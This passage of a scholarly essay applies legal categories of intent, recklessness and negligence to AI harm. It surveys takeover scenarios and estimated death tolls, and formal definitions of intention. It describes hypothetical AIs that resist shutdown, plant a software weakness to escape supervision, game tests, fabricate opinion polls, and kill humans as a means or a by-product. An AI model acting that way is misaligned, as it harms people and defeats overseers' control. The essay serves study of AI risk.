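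Arpaly's theory may seem less forgiving, since it does not require control and the agent's lack of good will shows in what it does. But people resent indifference in one another because the indifferent person could have recognised the injured person's claim but did not respond to it. If the agent could never have recognised such a claim, its lack of good will seems more like a stone's inability to hear than like contempt. A defender of blame could still insist that the victim's life counted for nothing in the agent's choice, and that this is enough to justify blame. That position is hard to refute, but accepting it means giving up the idea that a blameworthy agent has failed to do something it could have done.

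An agent that cannot care about people is indifferent to them in a fuller sense than a storm is, because it makes choices. It may compare options, predict their results, and work to protect the things that do count with it. Harm to people has no weight in those choices, and this is literally true of the agent whether or not anyone can blame it. A storm has no choices in which harm could have weight or lack it. The agent will also take another route if the harmful one becomes worse for something it does weigh, or if somebody closes that route off, whereas neither change would affect a storm. Any blame for what the agent does must fall on people who are able to care, such as someone who put it to work knowing what it would ignore.

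## What state of mind catastrophic scenarios assume

Many well-known scenarios of AI catastrophe involve an agent that makes choices and predicts their results but has no concern for people. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined an AI that could build things molecule by molecule and rearrange the solar system to suit its goal. Such an AI would neither hate nor love people, but they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". They would die unless its goal gave it a reason to spare them.

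### The indifference argument

The argument depends on an AI that is very capable but does not care about people. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends the possibility of such an AI with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what its final goal could be. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An AI could be highly intelligent in this sense and have no final goal except calculating the digits of pi or making as many paperclips as possible. Even if there are moral truths that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, an AI that plans brilliantly might lack the abilities needed to understand them. The thesis is only about what is possible, but Bostrom adds that an AI with the goal of calculating pi would probably be easier to build than one that valued human welfare.

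The AI must also have a reason to do something that harms people. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis provides one. Some intermediate goals, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal, so many different intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) had already described protecting themselves and acquiring resources as drives that AI systems would tend to have. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file tax returns because they have good reasons to, without any drive to do so. Similarly, the AI in this argument has no desire for conquest and takes resources only because they are useful.

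An AI with a modest goal may still use a lot of resources. Bostrom considers an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check does less for the goal than the one before, but the AI has no reason to stop if nothing else it could do would serve the goal better.

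Yudkowsky also put the argument in economic terms in an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan. A paperclip maximiser bears nobody ill will, but leaving a person alive has an opportunity cost, because the maximiser could have made paperclips from that person's atoms. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but found the rest of Yudkowsky's first premise too full of jargon to judge.

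Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares summed it up on the podcast Clearer Thinking by saying that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 5*, answers many reasons for hope, largely by arguing that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly.

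### What an indifferent AI would know

Bostrom's pi calculator cooperates with people until it "expects a greater number of decimals of pi" from destroying humanity than from continuing to cooperate. To form that expectation, it must have compared a future in which everyone is dead with one in which it keeps cooperating, so it foresees the deaths even though they are a side effect of calculating pi. If it is practically certain that people will die, it acts with knowledge under the *Model Penal Code*, and a jury could find under *Woollin* that it intended the deaths.

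However, an AI that is indifferent to harm may not foresee it. Bostrom notes that, in formal models of decision-making, information that will never affect an agent's decisions is worth nothing to it. An AI that gives human deaths no weight therefore has no reason of its own to predict them. It could in principle heat the oceans without forming a belief about what would happen to people. It would then lack knowledge in the legal sense, and it would not be wilfully blind either, because it would have taken no steps to avoid learning the truth.

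An AI powerful enough to take control of the world seems unlikely not to know that its side effects would kill people. People can switch machines off, build competing ones and defend the resources an AI wants, so the AI would need to predict what they will do. An AI that understands people well enough to defeat them will also know that they need air and food. This reasoning is much weaker for a limited system such as the agent that ended other users' jobs on a shared server. That agent didn't have to outwit the other users to finish its task, so it may never have predicted anything about them.

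### Deaths as a by-product and deaths as a means

Taken literally, Yudkowsky's line about atoms describes an AI that uses people, though it is usually read as describing a side effect. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, repeats the line and then gives several ways in which an AI that was truly indifferent to people might kill them.

In one scenario, an AI encloses the sun to collect its energy, and everyone on Earth dies when the planet freezes. These deaths are strictly a side effect, because the AI's plan would work equally well if everyone had already left the solar system, and it would have no reason to follow them. The AI is in the position of Strategic Bomber, except that it has not worried about the people it would kill.

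An AI could also burn the biosphere for fuel, people included. Soares points out that it would not have to choose between the biosphere and the sun. It could take both, since the living things on Earth contain more energy than the AI would use to collect them. The AI would need the bodies in this case, but it could still say that it intended to take the material and only foresaw the deaths. The cavers in Philippa Foot's example could say the same about using dynamite on the man blocking their way out, and the excuse is no better for an AI than for them. Quinn would call this direct agency, since the people's involvement serves the AI's purpose. But a forest that yielded the same energy would serve that purpose just as well, so the AI's interest in people is easy to redirect.

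Soares's remaining reason is that people who have just built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than they are, could build another that might be a real danger to the first. Soares thinks that killing people would be easier than monitoring them well enough to catch every attempt. Bostrom gives the same two motives in a footnote, where he writes that human beings might be threats and are certainly physical resources.

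If an AI kills people to stop them from building a rival, their deaths are its means, and it acts with purpose. It may care no more about people in themselves than the AI that encloses the sun, but it is not indifferent to whether they die, because their deaths further its plan. Unlike that AI, it would look for survivors, as Terror Bomber would, and try another method of killing if one failed. It would lose its reason to kill if people became unable to build a rival, whereas an AI that wanted the sun would still enclose it.

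### Three routes and their estimated death tolls

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Greenblatt, 2025), written for the research organisation Redwood Research, is the most detailed attempt to separate these possibilities. Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power, and estimates that about half of everyone alive would die, in expectation, with a 25% chance of literal extinction. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so the figures are best read as a careful person's guesses. They are still useful because Greenblatt separates the routes by which people might die, and these routes differ in what purpose the deaths serve.

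| Route to human deaths | What the deaths are to the AI | Legal level | Estimate, given a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion that destroys the conditions for life | A by-product | Knowledge, if the AI predicts them | About 30% of people die in expectation; 15% chance of extinction |
| Taking power or holding on to it | A means, where killing helps | Purpose | If expansion has not caused extinction, about 25% die in expectation; 5% chance of extinction |
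| A wish to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing | The goal | Purpose | 8% chance that many die; 4% chance of extinction |

Industrial expansion would kill people, for instance by boiling the oceans or taking the biosphere apart for energy and material. Deaths from the struggle for power depend more on how strong the AI is. A weaker AI has more reason to kill large numbers of people because it cannot be sure of winning otherwise, and several AIs could kill many people in failed attempts to take power before any of them succeeded. An AI might also spare people during the struggle because it temporarily needed human allies.

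Greenblatt thinks the wish to kill, the motive most familiar from films, contributes the least to the risk. An AI could acquire preferences about people because they featured so heavily in its training, and some of those preferences could be terrible for them. But Greenblatt expects an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the people alive now.

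On these estimates, deaths as a by-product are the largest category, followed closely by deaths as a means. An account of AI catastrophe that considered only indifference or only hostility would miss much of the danger.

### Whether a little concern would be enough

The argument from industrial expansion depends heavily on whether the AI gives people no weight or very little. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Through this delay, the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. An AI with even an extremely small motive to keep people alive might therefore do so, though perhaps by keeping them in a shelter while it destroyed everything outside.

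Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a similar argument in a reply to Soares. Christiano guessed that an AI would gain somewhere between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing people. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and people would willingly spend far more to help aliens or to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Preferences form messily, so Christiano finds it quite plausible that an AI would end up caring a little, one way or the other, about the civilisation that made it. If an AI would gain so little by killing people, a slight dislike of them could decide the outcome as easily as a slight fondness.

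Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85%. This estimate includes motives other than concern for people. Other beings who care about people, such as aliens that the AI meets later, might give it something in exchange for keeping people alive. An AI that spared people for this reason would still be indifferent to the people themselves, and they would be safe only as long as it expected something in return.

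A small motive might also fail to save anyone. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay mattered a great deal to it. Several AIs might be competing so fiercely that none could slow down without losing. Or the AI might never get around to saving people, as people and organisations often neglect easy things that they care about only slightly. Greenblatt gives these exceptions a combined chance of about 20%, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. After some smaller adjustments, the estimated chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity is about 25%. A small motive helps much less on the other two routes, because an AI that needs to kill people to win, or wants them dead, would hold back only if it cared about them a great deal.

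Whether a slight concern for people is enough to stop an AI from killing them also depends on whether the AI measures its losses as a fraction of everything it could ever have or adds them up star by star. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that loses one unit of value for each person it kills, gains 1,000 units for each star it uses for its own ends, and gains 10 for each star it gives to people. This AI would never give people a star, but it would give up as many as 8 million stars to avoid killing 8 billion people. If waiting to spare people meant losing a billionth of the resources within reach, and that came to a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, this AI would not wait, because it would have to value each life at more than about twelve stars to do so. Greenblatt acknowledges that the result depends on the AI's exact preferences.

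Another objection, from Soares, is that a small amount of the right concern is almost as hard to produce as a large amount. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something rather like people. But such an AI could replace people with a version it liked better, just as people who decided to preserve the natural world might well change it deeply to suit their own tastes, for example by ending the suffering of wild animals. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, in the supplement to the 2025 book, makes the same point. It argues that an AI that has acquired part of human values does not necessarily have all of them at a low weight, and that it would have to care about people "in precisely the right way".

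Such an AI would care about some human things but give no weight to the survival of the actual people it replaced. For them, it would be as dangerous as an AI that cared only about paperclips. This is the best answer to Christiano, but it shows only that an AI's concern could fail to cover existing people. Soares also says repeatedly in the discussion that the post explains why a wholly indifferent AI would kill people, and that a separate argument is needed to show that an AI would be wholly indifferent. Christiano knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that justifies much confidence in such indifference. The same commenter on Greenblatt's notes, who accepts the basic reasoning, puts the chance of even a little caring at no more than 10–15%. Neither 85% nor 15% can have much evidence behind it if two people who share a framework arrive at such different estimates.

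Christiano thought a takeover was about as likely as not to kill billions of people, but mostly for reasons other than complete indifference. The most likely reason was a conflict between powerful AIs. A few days' head start could decide which AI wins a war, even though it makes almost no difference to what AIs as a whole can eventually obtain, so each might develop as fast as possible and ruin the human habitat in the process. The deaths would be a by-product that the AIs could clearly foresee, but each AI might give people some weight and still judge that winning mattered more. In that respect it would resemble the commuter who runs a red light hoping that nobody is on the crossing.

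### Catastrophes with no single culprit

In Christiano's scenario, each AI at least chooses to take part in a conflict. Such a choice is hard to find in the Production Web, a story Critch and Russell (2023) tell in *TASRA*, their classification of large-scale risks from AI.

The scenario begins when competing technology firms sell software that helps managers make decisions. The managers find that it can do nearly all their work. Companies that insist on keeping human workers are slower and more expensive than automated competitors, and they fall behind. In time almost every company is either automated or bankrupt. At first most people are better off, because goods are cheap and many who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay.

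Automated companies in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing then begin to trade mainly with one another, and eventually they need no outside input. Each company pursues a loose mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which its software learned by imitating human executives. Once the companies no longer need people, they lose their reason to keep them alive and reasonably content. Farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen run short, and by the time everyone agrees that the companies are doing harm, they are too well protected and too necessary to shut down.

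The harm is a by-product throughout, but it is hard to say that anyone acts knowing what their own conduct will cause. One company's software could correctly predict both the oxygen shortage and that it would happen whatever that company did. The managers who first bought the software were not aware of any such risk. Board members become concerned later, and any who were aware of a substantial risk and could still have acted might be reckless, though by then few of them can change much.

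Concern in a single agent would not help much either, because a company whose software gave real weight to human welfare would be in the same position as the companies that kept their human workers. Greenblatt lists this kind of competition as an exception to the argument from slight concern, and it can begin long before any AI takes over. The economy in this story does not choose anything, so it is not indifferent to people in the way the pi calculator is, any more than a storm is.

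The story is fiction, but parts of it have precedents. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the value of the US stock market within minutes. No company had planned it. People stepped in and reversed the damage, but they cannot do so in the Production Web.

### Classifications that use states of mind

Critch and Russell sort risks by accountability: whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted together, and whether they acted deliberately. The Production Web belongs to their first type, diffusion of responsibility, in which nobody in particular is primarily responsible. The other five types concern the people who create or use a technology. Its effects may be bigger or worse than they expected, its creators may be willfully indifferent to the consequences, and criminals or states may turn it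 into a weapon.

In legal terms, weaponisation is a clear case of purpose. Creators who are surprised by the size or nature of an effect are negligent if they should have foreseen it, and otherwise not at fault. In one of the stories, an advice chatbot does well in six months of testing, then becomes so popular that more than half of people in their twenties use it. Whole groups of friends leave their jobs or colleges together because it has told each of them to distance themselves from whatever is causing them stress. The tests did not include groups of friends, and whether that omission was negligent depends on how obvious the problem would have been to a reasonable developer.

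Willful indifference is harder to classify. In the story that illustrates it, a company called X-corp has an automated system that tests changes to its product and keeps those that attract more users. The system learns to make users cause problems for each other that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain that nobody is checking whether the product benefits its users, but it never seems a convenient time to change a profitable strategy. An outside audit finds nothing wrong because the system is too opaque to analyse.

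Once the employees have complained, the company's managers are aware of a risk, and if it is substantial and unjustified they are reckless. They may not be strictly indifferent, since people who are waiting for a convenient time may be giving the users some weight. Critch and Russell describe this type in their conclusion as "willfully accepted side effects of other goals", which would cover a manager who deeply regretted the harm as well as one who never thought about it. In the story, the users' problems are a side effect of growth for the managers, but the system, in so far as it has aims, uses those problems to gain users.

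*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach to the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. It distinguishes four areas of risk, partly by the AI's own state of mind. In misuse, a user deliberately gets the AI to cause harm. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the AI causes harm without knowing that it will. Structural risks are harms that arise among many people, organisations and AI systems and that no human or AI intends. A web summary of the paper, *Risk Areas*, includes among these the gradual loss of human control over political and economic decisions, which is roughly what happens in the Production Web.

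The distinction between misalignment and mistakes resembles the legal one between knowledge and lower levels of culpability, but "knowingly" is broader here than in law. An AI knowingly causes a harm, in this sense, if it does so for a reason that is present somewhere in the system or its training and that the system could in principle have predicted. It doesn't have to be able to put that reason into words. If a model marks down loan applications from members of a minority because part of it responds to their status, that counts as misalignment, even if nothing in the model resembles a belief that it is being unfair. A human loan officer with the same unconscious bias would not have knowledge under the *Model Penal Code*.

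A mistake, by contrast, happens because the system lacks relevant information. The paper's examples include an AI that jokes about death to a user without having been told that the user is at a funeral, one that runs a power grid and overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance, and one that designs a chemical compound without realising how destructive it is. On this scheme, the agent that stopped everyone's jobs on the shared server made a mistake if nothing in it or its training would have let it predict the loss. If it had that information, it was misaligned, whether it overlooked the other users, took a chance or didn't care.

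The scheme has no separate category for recklessness. An AI that thinks there is a one in ten chance it will destroy someone's data is aware of the danger but does not know that the harm will happen. Shah and colleagues grouped risks that call for similar precautions, and they say that their categories overlap and are not exhaustive, so the gap is not an error. However, it makes it difficult to say where an AI that knowingly puts other people's interests at risk belongs.

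Several examples of misalignment combine different states of mind. In one, an AI programmer has learned to want its code accepted, whether or not the code is good. It writes mediocre tests and takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to notice. When its developers come to trust it and give it more access, it plants a weakness in the software so that it can release code without supervision. The AI foresees bad code as a by-product of getting more code accepted, but it evades supervision on purpose, as a means to that end. In another example, an AI helping to plan a city knows that most people would dislike its plan but believes that they would approve if they knew better, so it invents opinion polls in the plan's favour and hides complaints. This AI gives people's interests weight, or thinks it does, but still deceives them on purpose.

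Shah and colleagues consider severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, and they leave mistakes out of their approach. Testing and other ordinary safety engineering already make severe accidents rare. They think the most plausible exceptions are military uses, where competition could lead people to deploy AI despite the risks, and research that produces a dangerous technology before anyone understands it. They also observe that mistakes come from a lack of ability or information, so making AI systems more capable should reduce them.

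Greater capability can prevent harm if the AI would avoid that harm once it foresaw it. A more capable version of the grid operator would notice the damaged line and reroute the power. But greater capability improves an agent's predictions without making it care about what it predicts. If an AI has overlooked a harm it does not care about, a more capable version will foresee the harm and go ahead. In legal terms, it will have moved from negligence to knowledge. Harmful behaviour that looks like a mistake in a weak system could therefore turn out to be misalignment in a stronger one with the same goals.

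Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that AGI that does what its users want creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. They think alignment methods that don't increase it are possible in principle. An obedient AI used by a murderer might give the victims no weight beyond what its user gives them. The deaths would be the user's purpose, but the AI's own state of mind might be no different from that of the misaligned paperclip maximiser.

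### The dispute over "accident" and "misuse"

People often reduce these classifications to accident and misuse. The AI researcher David Krueger objects to the pair in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), where "x-risk" means a risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. He argues that "misuse" suggests someone set out to destroy the world, which almost nobody wants to do, while "accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen the disaster, which excuses the developers. He expects something in between, because most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. Without regulation, he expects companies to deploy AI recklessly or negligently because much of the harm would fall on others. He therefore regards most of the risk as structural and compares it to climate change.

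Several people replied that "accident" does not excuse anyone. The official inquiry into the Three Mile Island nuclear accident had the word in its name and still assigned much blame. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still hold Boeing responsible. One commenter thought "structural" was worse in this respect, because it suggests that the fault lay in the structure rather than with any particular person or organisation. Another defended the pair of words as a way to explain the subject to newcomers, who tend to assume that any talk of AI killing everyone is about someone who wants it to.

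The participants were partly arguing about two different questions. Defenders of the word "accident" use it to mean that the people who switched on the AI did not want the disaster. Krueger takes it to mean also that they did not know about the risk or had no reason to know. Calling a catastrophe an accident in the defenders' sense rules out only purpose, one of the four legal levels of fault. The people who switched on the AI could still have acted knowingly, recklessly, negligently or without fault.

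Someone then suggested replacing "accident" with "recklessness" or "gross negligence", which seems to be what Krueger wanted. Another commenter objected that a researcher who hears about the risk of recklessness may think, "I don't feel 'reckless' at my day job", and conclude that the warning is for somebody else. Talking about developers' psychology also draws attention away from the AI's properties, which make it dangerous or safe regardless of what its developers feel.

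The second point is right, and it is a good reason to describe the AI and its developers separately. The first is a sound prediction about how people react, but it relies on a mistaken idea of recklessness. The legal test concerns awareness of the risk, and a person can meet it without feeling reckless. Critch and Russell note that in 2023 leading AI scientists and executives signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Signatories who kept building more powerful systems would find it hard to claim they were unaware of the risk, though they could still argue that it was small or that the benefits justified it.

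## Formal definitions of intent, recklessness and indifference

Computer scientists have tried to define intention without relying on mind reading or on what a system reports about itself. Most of their definitions depend on what the agent would have done in a different situation. If the agent would have chosen differently had the outcome been inevitable or impossible, it acted at least partly for the sake of that outcome. Otherwise, the outcome was a side effect. Bratman's Terror Bomber, who follows the children when they move, acts for the sake of their deaths in this sense, while his Strategic Bomber does not.

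Other changes to the situation can separate recklessness, negligence and indifference, as a small example shows.

### Two routes and four agents

Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 to an agent. Route A uses a shared server and always finishes the task, but has a 30% chance of destroying other people's work. Route B uses an older machine and harms nobody, but finishes only 90% of the time, so its expected value is 9. Let L be the weight the agent gives to the loss of other people's work, on the same scale. The agent takes Route A if its expected value, 10 − 0.3L, is more than 9, which means L is below about 3.3.

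Suppose the true loss is 20. An agent that knew the risk and gave the loss its full weight would value Route A at 10 − 6 = 4 and take Route B. Four other agents take Route A, each for a different reason.

The indifferent agent gives the loss no weight (L = 0), so it values Route A at 10. The reckless agent knows the risk but sets L at 2, so it values Route A at 9.4. The negligent agent gives the loss its full weight of 20 but believes the risk is only 1%, so it values Route A at 9.8. The purposeful agent also gives the loss no weight and values Route A at 10, but it needs the space that other people's jobs take up. There is a 30% chance that such jobs are on the server, and Route A always finishes only because its first command clears them away.

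A log of the first run would not distinguish these agents, but three changes to the situation do.

| Agent | Value it puts on Route A | Route B improved to 96% | Other people's jobs locked | Risk estimate corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 10 | Stays with A | Stays with A | Stays with A |
| Reckless | 9.4 | Switches to B | Stays with A | Stays with A |
| Negligent | 9.8 | Stays with A | Stays with A | Switches to B |
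| Purposeful | 10 | Stays with A | Switches to B | Stays with A |

Improving Route B raises its value to 9.6, which is enough to make the reckless agent switch to it. The improvement has to be modest. At 99%, Route B would be worth 9.9 and the negligent agent would switch too, since even a 1% chance of losing 20 outweighs a gain of 0.1.

Locking the other jobs so that no command can end them removes the harm. Three of the agents then have no more reason to avoid Route A than before. The purposeful agent can finish on the server only when the server happens to be empty, so the value it gives Route A falls to 7. Correcting the risk estimate affects only the negligent agent, which then values Route A at 4.

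The indifferent agent never switches. To change its choice, somebody would have to close Route A or add a cost that the agent weighs, such as a fee of more than 1.

The example also shows that the legal levels depend on the situation as well as the agent. An agent with L = 0.5 is reckless when it takes Route A at a 30% risk. If the harm were certain, Route A would still be worth 9.5 to it, so it would still take the route, now with knowledge rather than recklessness. The reckless agent in the table would not take Route A if it thought the risk was above 50%.

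### Fixing the outcome in advance

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, describe an agent's situation with a causal model. The model has variables for the action and its results, equations for how they affect one another, probabilities for whatever the agent is unsure about, and a utility for each way things could turn out. Their definition of intention has two steps. An agent that does *a* intends to affect a set of variables O if some alternative *a′* would be at least as good once O was fixed at the values that *a* would give it:

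EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′*, with O fixed as *a* would leave it)

EU is expected utility, and O must be part of the smallest set of variables for which this holds. In the second step, the agent intends the value of O it most prefers among those it thinks *a* could produce. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives. Survival is the better result, so he intends it, even if the patient dies during the operation.

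The definition uses sets because an agent can have more than one sufficient reason for acting. For example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch because he wants both of them dead. If he learned that the bomb would make no difference to Rufus, he would still plant it to kill Sibella, and vice versa. Under a test that fixed one death at a time, he would count as intending neither. The same test would miss the intent of an AI agent that wanted both the memory and the disk space taken up by other people's jobs.

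Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found a fault in the second step. They imagine a recommender system that earns reward when a user keeps watching. Addictive videos achieve this. The system would be surest of its reward if the user fell asleep with the app running, but it cannot make that happen. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the system intends the user to "watch" by falling asleep, because that is the best outcome, and does not intend the watching that its addictive videos cause.

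Ward and colleagues therefore drop the requirement that an intended outcome be the best one. Under their definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good as the chosen one, were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. The outcome counts as intended only in circumstances where the agent's choice affects whether it happens. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to collect the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want the fire even if the car were certain to be destroyed without it. The definition also covers outcomes that are means to a goal. For example, a robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee intends to stay on, because it would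 not resist if nobody could switch it off.

They also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a causal path from the agent's decision to something it values. In the two-route example, the loss of other people's work leads to nothing that the indifferent agent values, so the agent cannot intend it.

Both definitions depend on which alternatives the analyst considers. One alternative for the purposeful agent is to run its job on the server without the command that clears it. If someone else were about to clear the server anyway, this alternative would be just as good as Route A, so the agent intends the clearing. But if the only alternative is Route B, which runs on another machine, an empty server does not make Route B any better, so the clearing does not count as intended. Blocking the harm avoids this particular difficulty, because the purposeful agent then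 gives up Route A even if Route B is the only alternative.

Whether an outcome counts as intended also depends on the choice of variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner apply their definition to Thomson's looped track, where the trolley stops only if it hits the man. If one variable records whether the trolley hits him and another records whether he dies, the person who pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, she intends his death. They think the single variable is appropriate if she cannot even imagine the trolley hitting the man without killing him. Bennett's claim that Terror Bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead becomes a question about which variables to use, and that question is no easier to answer. The purposeful agent on the server has the same excuse. It needs the space, and the loss only follows from taking it, so it would clear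 the jobs just as readily if everyone had backups.

### Testing for intent from behaviour

Ward and colleagues also give a version of their definition that requires no access to an agent's beliefs or goals. An observer fixes the outcome in the real environment and checks whether the agent's behavior changes. They prove that this version agrees with the first for an agent that makes the best choice after every such intervention and departs from its default only when doing so is strictly better.

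They apply the test to an agent trained on levels of the video game CoinRun where the coin was always at the far end. When other researchers put the coin in front of the agent, it still ran to the end. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour, although the agent had collected the coin on every successful training run. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once it had the coin.

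Ward and colleagues tested the language model GPT-4 by changing the situation described in the prompt. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him medical help.

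In another trial, GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. More likely, it had not recognised what the text was until the user named the explosive. The added sentence was supposed to make the outcome the same whatever GPT-4 did, but it may also have corrected GPT-4's belief about the text, and correcting a belief is what exposes the negligent agent in the two-route example. Ward and colleagues mention another possibility, that GPT-4 understood the text all along and the new wording shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. An experimenter has to change one thing at a time, which is hard when the only way to change the situation is to reword the prompt.

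### Side effects that are almost certain

Under all of these definitions, Bob does not intend to destroy Alice's car, however sure he was that the fire would reach it. That result is acceptable for purpose, but it leaves out oblique intent. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) shows this gap with the Law Commission's example of a man who bombs an aircraft for a payout. The payout is worth 100 to him, going shopping instead is worth 1, and the passengers' deaths are worth some negative amount *k*, so bombing the plane is worth 100 + *k*. If the payout were coming anyway, he would go shopping and have 101. He therefore intends the payout, but not the deaths, which only reduce the value of his plan.

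Ashton adds a separate definition for such cases. An agent that intends some other result obliquely intends a side effect if either of two probabilities is above a threshold C:

P(side effect | action) > C, or P(side effect | action and intended result) > C

The second condition follows the Law Commission's 1993 wording, so it covers a bomb that will probably fail. Neither condition refers to what the agent values, and an investigator can apply the first without knowing what the agent was trying to do. A disadvantage is that the definition includes trivial effects, and Ashton notes that the bomber also obliquely intends not to go shopping. The definition also treats an agent that regrets a near-certain harm like one that gives it no weight, as the law of knowledge does. None of the four agents in the two-route example obliquely intends the loss, unless C is as low as 30%.

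Ashton's definition of direct intent has the opposite problem. An agent directly intends a result if it had a choice, could observe or infer the result, could foresee that its action might cause it, and aimed for it. The aim may be explicit, but it is also implicit whenever the agent had an alternative it thought less likely to cause the result. Route B never destroys anyone's work, so all four agents meet this condition and count as directly intending the harm. Ashton defends the clause as a description of what courts do. A man who fires a gun he knows to be loaded at somebody's head can hardly say that he did not aim to hurt the victim. Ashton also recognizes that a self-driving car that always chose the action least likely to hurt anyone might never leave the garage. The clause may be a useful rule for a cautious planner, but as a definition of purpose it removes the distinctions that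 the rest of criminal law relies on.

Definitions that refer to an agent's estimates also assume that it makes some. Ashton points out that a system trained by model-free reinforcement learning learns which actions lead to reward without building a model of the world, so it may never explicitly predict the results of its actions. An investigator could examine every part of such a system and find no estimate of the risk, which would leave its behaviour as the only evidence.

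### Recklessness and negligence as numbers

There is much less formal work on the lower levels. The most useful is Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blameworthiness, which starts from how much an action raised the probability of a bad outcome compared with an alternative. For Route A compared with Route B, the increase is 0.3 − 0 = 0.3. The measure falls if the alternative would have been much worse for the agent, so a man who could have saved his friend only by dying is not very blameworthy for the friend's death.

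The probabilities can be the ones the agent should have had instead of its own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who was too lazy to read a drug's warning about a heart condition and gave the drug to a patient with that condition, killing him. They would judge the doctor by the probability he should have had. The negligent agent's blameworthiness for taking Route A is at most 0.01 on its own estimate, but up to 0.3 on the estimate it should have had. This is a reasonable way to formalize negligence, but the other three agents get the same score because the measure doesn't depend on whether the agent wanted the harm or how much it cared about it.

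The measure also gives low individual scores to people who cause a disaster together. If each of many fishermen is justifiably confident that the others will overfish, his catch hardly changes the chance that the stock collapses, so his blameworthiness is low. The group, treated as a single agent, scores close to 1. The companies in the Production Web would likewise score low individually and high as a group. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide the group's blame among its members.

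*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) instead puts all the levels on one scale. It gives an autonomous system an "intention quotient" towards a set of harmful states, calculated from a model of its environment, and suggests that recklessness and negligence would appear as middling values. The two-route example shows the problem with this. Negligence and purpose differ in kind, and an agent that badly misjudges a risk may do exactly what a malicious one would. The thesis acknowledges that a car that breaks the speed limit only in low-speed areas may look as if it is speeding on purpose, when an inspection of its beliefs would show that it was trying to drive as fast as the limit allowed.

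For organisations that deploy AI, *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) looks for recklessness in the certificate that validates a system before use. One of its examples of recklessness is deploying a high-stakes system with no validation procedure. Its example of negligence is a company that never built the means to discover that its diagnostic AI, trained mostly on patients from one demographic group, works badly for others. Skipping validation is not always reckless, however, because a company that skips it without ever having considered that the system might fail is unaware of the risk, and so is at most negligent under the *Model Penal Code*.

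Ashton observes that when software takes the same small risk many times, the chance of at least one bad outcome can become very high. An agent that takes Route A once has a 30% chance of destroying someone's work. Over ten independent runs, the chance of this happening at least once is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A company that runs the agent on a thousand servers and knows the figure for one run is practically certain that somebody will lose their work, even though each run may be merely reckless.

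### Objectives that leave something out

In the two-route example, the indifferent agent harms people only because the risky route happens to be slightly better for its goal. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that in some conditions, the harm from omitting something people value from an AI's objective is unlimited.

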